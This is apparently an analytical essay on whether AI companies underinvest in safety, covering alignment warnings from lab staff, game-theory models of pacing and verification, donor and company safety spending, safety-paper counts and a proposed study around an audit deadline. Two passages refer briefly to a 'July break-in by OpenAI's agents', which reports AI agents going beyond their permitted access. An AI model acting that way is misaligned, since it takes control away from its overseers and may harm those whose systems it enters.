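On September 8, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that a solution was not clearly on track.

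Anthropic's "bumpers" proposal covers the first human-level systems, and Hubinger was talking about what comes after them, so his statement doesn't mean that the company has no plan for its next model. But anyone who had assumed that Anthropic knew how to align superintelligence now had a senior employee's word that it didn't.

Such candor makes it harder to believe the promise that alignment will be solved in time. It could also encourage action, just as a credible warning makes someone more likely to volunteer in the volunteer's dilemma. The state legislators cited the recent incidents as a "warning shot" and treated alignment as an unsolved problem.

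Yet Pachocki's essay nearly replaces one vague promise with another. He no longer assures readers that OpenAI will solve alignment, but he looks forward to shared safety bars without saying who will write them or when. If a company expects a shared bar soon, it has a reason not to spend money on a stricter one of its own. The new promise is still better in one respect, because Pachocki wants companies to slow down while they wait, whereas the plan to solve alignment later let them continue at full speed.

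Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, but he outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Anthropic also took what Amodei calls first steps toward following these principles voluntarily, so at least one company was trying to define the safety standard instead of just waiting for it.

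### A waiting game inside a prisoner's dilemma

Axios called the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, which fits Anthropic's warning that whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. But the comparison doesn't quite fit the company's statement that it would slow down if others verifiably did, because in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by racing even if its rivals slow down.

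The difference can depend on how much one company's restraint achieves. In the earlier example of two rivals deciding whether to hold back a model, holding back cost a company $30 million in sales and was worth $20 million to each of the two, so each was better off releasing its model, no matter what the other did.

Now suppose one careless company is enough to cause most accidents, so restraint by only one is worth just $5 million to each. If both hold back, each still gains $10 million. A company that releases while its rival holds back gains only $5 million, so it would rather hold back too. But a company that holds back alone loses $25 million, so it should hold back only if it is more than 83% sure that its rival will. These companies could do without a penalty if they had a very reliable way to check on each other.

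Public statements can't show which version is closer to the truth, because a company that planned to cheat would also say it was willing to slow down if others did. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that rivals who can watch each other may keep pacing even when each is tempted to race. Both the hopeful version and theirs depend on verification, which is hard because a company can hide a training run much more easily than a country can a missile silo.

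Companies and governments are waiting for one another to build verification tools and write the first version of the rules. A good method for detecting secret training runs could serve all of them, so each has some reason to let another pay for it. The July statement asked Washington to support that work, the state legislators asked companies to arrange their own verification, and the White House told companies to police themselves. But the Trump administration opposes robust regulation, so it is not simply waiting for someone else to set a strict limit. Competition with China and a different view of the risk explain its position better than a belief that alignment will be solved anyway.

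Anyone willing to go first also faces unsolved scientific problems. Amodei's proposed speed limit would need a reliable measure of how fast AI is improving, but METR's estimates for Anthropic varied too widely to show whether the company's pace had doubled.

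## Has spending on AI safety stalled?

Donors are spending much more on AI safety than a year ago. It is harder to tell whether AI companies are too, because hardly any of them publish what they spend. Whether spending has stalled also depends on what counts as a stall.

Whether spending on AI safety has stalled depends on whether it is measured in dollars, as a share of research spending, or against the work needed. For example, a company might raise its safety budget from $200 million to $300 million while its whole research budget doubles from $10 billion to $20 billion. Its safety spending would grow by half, but the share would fall from 2% to 1.5%. If $200 million was enough for the last models and the next ones need twice as much safety work, the company would also be $100 million short.

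Spending figures can show whether others are making up for a company's low spending on AI safety, but not how much the company would have spent if nobody had promised to solve alignment later.

### Donors and governments

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares what the main donors gave in 2025 with what they expected to give in 2026. Manifund runs a platform for funding charitable projects. Many of the bulletin's numbers are best guesses from public information.

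| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | 2026 figure covers all catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | No list of AI safety grants published by November 1 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Target from a page Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Upper limit, and includes other causes |
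| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million | Target from a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Leaves out some smaller 2026 rounds |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million | Some money passes through two funders |

The total more than triples, from about $570 million to $1.85 billion, but the real increase is probably smaller. Coefficient's public database listed $241 million in grants from its AI fund for 2026 by mid-October, compared with $324 million for all of 2025. But the database leaves out a $160 million grant to an organization called Resolution, and including it would put 2026 well ahead. Five of the other funders have figures for both years that aren't based on the targets above, and their combined giving is on course to double, from $67 million to $136 million.

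A few people provide much of this money. Coefficient, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, gave almost three-quarters of the 2025 total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund nearly doubled its giving because Moskovitz joined its existing donor, Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn gave $34 million, about as much as the whole fund gave the year before.

In terms of the volunteer's dilemma, donors have volunteered. Their funding is evidence against the idea that nobody makes up for what companies leave undone, although donors can't delay a release.

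Public funding for outside research looks much smaller. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million for independent alignment research, some of it from companies and charities. Canada's share is $1 million for four projects, each receiving up to $165,000 a year, according to Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*. The chipmaker NVIDIA has separately promised British researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over five years, for work on making AI agents safe and secure. These figures exclude what governments spend running their own safety institutes.

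The AI industry's joint safety fund seems to have stalled. Leading developers and philanthropic partners set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with more than $10 million. One round attracted over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. But Manifund lists no new grants from the fund since December 2025 and thinks it is winding down. Free-riding is one possible reason, though Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have also funded the Alignment Project.

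### What the companies disclose

Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues noted in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. That still seems largely true. Tsoy's 2026 paper on the subject is a theoretical model, and the most direct attempt to collect data mostly shows how little companies reveal.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, sent a survey to nine AI developers for its report card, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). It asked how many technical staff worked mainly on safety, and whether they worked on current products or longer-term research. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta returned the survey without giving a number. The Chinese company Z.ai reported "10+", all working on product safety. The other four companies didn't return the survey.

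Outsiders have tried to count safety staff. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* puts the number of full-time technical safety researchers at about 600, up from 300 in 2022, or 26% growth a year. Non-technical staff rose from 100 to 500. The count relies partly on published research and includes only 30 people at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure looks too low, because the company named eight safety subteams and projects in its survey answer, and its Superalignment team alone had about 25 people in 2024. OpenAI reported a 77% rise in staff contributions to safety but gave no headcount.

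Papers are easier to count. The institute's list covers research that could help prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI. It excludes papers on hallucinations, as well as the documents companies release with each model.

| Safety papers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
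| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 40 | 41 | 24 |

The total hardly changed in 2025, and without Anthropic it fell from 29 to 21 papers. At their early pace, the companies would publish about 58 papers in 2026. But a company can do more research and publish less of it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that frontier labs are "disclosing less", and OpenAI now puts some of its unfinished safety research on a blog. The institute's staff also took over the list from Zach Stein-Perlman of the website AI Lab Watch in mid-2025, so the counts before and after may not be strictly comparable.

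These counts leave out everything else the companies publish, so they don't show what share of AI research concerns safety. Stanford HAI concludes in its chapter on "responsible AI" that this work is growing but not keeping pace with deployment. That category also includes privacy and data ownership, so the conclusion is weak evidence about alignment.

Safety's share of AI spending has probably fallen. Training costs for leading models have grown about 3.5-fold a year, far faster than the number of safety researchers. This is only weak evidence because it compares money with people, but spending per safety researcher would have had to rise enormously for safety spending to grow as fast as training costs.

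### Current products and future models

A company has to make its chatbot reasonably safe to sell it, whatever the company believes about the future. If people expect someone else to solve alignment, they are more likely to neglect safety research on systems that don't exist yet. Total safety spending could therefore grow while that research stalls.

The available figures don't cleanly separate work on future AI systems from other safety work. The list of papers mixes research on deceptive models with tests of whether today's models could help someone build a weapon. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns a large stake in OpenAI, funds the safety of AI models under the same program as defenses against biological threats and cyberattacks. Some funds are clearly for future systems, but they can be very small. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI that lets people correct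 it or shut it down, gave $132,000 in its first round to eight of more than 100 applicants.

Grades in the AI Safety Index fit the idea that companies put current products first. A panel of seven experts gave Anthropic a B- for its handling of current harms, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. For preparing to control systems that match or exceed human abilities, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies failed. But the grades measure practices rather than spending, and nobody yet knows how to prepare for such systems well enough to earn an A.

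Of the eight companies graded in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) in December and again in July 2026, seven received lower overall grades the second time, and only Meta improved. The average fell from 1.56 to 1.39, on a scale where a C is worth 2. The top three companies' scores hardly changed. The institute had also added measures of safety incidents and military use, which may explain part of the fall.

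Reviewers also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. The index only covers evidence up to June 3, so it leaves out the July break-in by OpenAI's agents and the safety measures that followed.

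### Why companies might spend too little

Several explanations could produce low spending, but they predict different patterns.

| Explanation | Where spending should be weakest | What should raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Promises of a later solution | Work that people expect AI or another party to do | Doubt about the promise, or a clear statement of who must act |
| Competition | Anything that delays a release or uses scarce chips | A rule that also binds rivals, or a long lead |
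| Too few researchers | Anything that needs specialists, with many vacancies and rising pay | Training, since extra money would mostly raise salaries |
| Too few good research problems | Work on future systems, with grant money left over | A discovery that opens up new questions |
| Weak liability | Harms for which nobody can easily sue | Lawsuits, court rulings or stricter insurance |

Competition is the explanation with the most direct evidence. Anthropic cited it when it gave up its unilateral promise to pause, and OpenAI's safety policy lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that it had deployed its model widely among its own staff before outside testers finished their work; waiting for them would have delayed that deployment.

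The *International AI Safety Report* explains why AI companies are prone to cutting corners. Training a model is expensive but serving one more customer is cheap, so a small lead can win a company much of the market. The report compares this with early airlines, which had high fixed costs and thin profit margins and sometimes saved money on safety procedures. It also notes that an unsafe model could damage a company's reputation, which gives the company a reason to spend more on safety.

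There is also some evidence that liability prompts companies to do more safety work. Families have filed a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged suicide, and OpenAI has added tests for self-harm and emotional reliance to the standard set it runs before a launch. The added tests are consistent with liability having an effect, though bad publicity might also explain them. Nobody can yet bring a similar lawsuit over an AI catastrophe, because none has happened.

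Big donors seem to lack people who can run large safety projects, while beginners with decent ideas lack money. In 2026, the small funding program grantmaking.ai had $1 million to give away and received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, but the money covered only 33. The endorsements are modest evidence that there are projects worth funding, though reviewers can endorse a project that later proves useless. Coefficient, a much larger funder, is looking for founders to start new safety organizations and offers some of them $200 million or more.

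The explanation that vague promises hold up investment has weaker support. Z.ai says it has an internal plan for keeping highly capable AI under control but hasn't published it because the field is changing fast and the solutions are uncertain. The index's reviewers criticized Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek for leaving safety research to government guidance, which they called "complete passivity". The three companies seem to be waiting for a requirement, but this doesn't show that any of them expects alignment to be solved anyway.

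Some companies may not believe in the danger, in which case they aren't waiting for anyone to solve the problem. The French company Mistral came last in the index, and the institute reports that the company's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI.

### A study built around a deadline

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. The deadline gives researchers a dated event to study. There may be more, since three bills in Congress would set up a regulator with the power to block dangerous models.

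Researchers could compare companies that the deadline covers with similar ones that it doesn't, by collecting quarterly figures for safety staff, money, computing power and days of delay from a year or two before the deadline to a year or two after. Suppose safety staff grew from 100 to 160 at the covered companies and from 50 to 60 at the others. If the covered companies had also grown by 20%, they would have reached about 120, so the deadline could account for the other 40. Researchers should count the audits separately from research on future models, since companies might fund one by cutting the other.

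A binding rule makes it hard to tell the causes apart because it both tells a company what to do and stops rivals from gaining by doing less. Researchers would therefore also need to study detailed voluntary guidance, such as the good practice that the UK AI Security Institute is developing. If spending rises when the guidance appears, companies were probably waiting to learn what to do. If it rises only once a rule binds everyone, competition is the better explanation. If budgets and salaries rise but staff numbers don't, safety researchers are scarce. If the money goes unspent even though qualified people are available, good projects are scarce. A jump in spending after a court ruling would point to liability.

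That still wouldn't isolate the effect of a promise, since a company can wait for guidance without believing that anyone will solve alignment. A more direct test could use the method of the carbon removal experiments. Researchers would randomly assign half of a group of grantmakers to read about OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and the rest to read something neutral. Each grantmaker would then divide real money between safety projects and other causes. If the first group gave less to safety overall, the promise would have reduced investment. If they gave the same amount but shifted it toward safety work that AI can't soon do, that might be a sensible response.

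The company study would have very few subjects, and other events could easily hide the effect of the deadline, as the July break-in might have done. Companies would also have a reason to relabel ordinary product work as safety once someone started counting safety work. So researchers would have to set their definitions in advance and apply them to old payroll and computing records. The newly hired auditors could check those records, if their contracts give them access.
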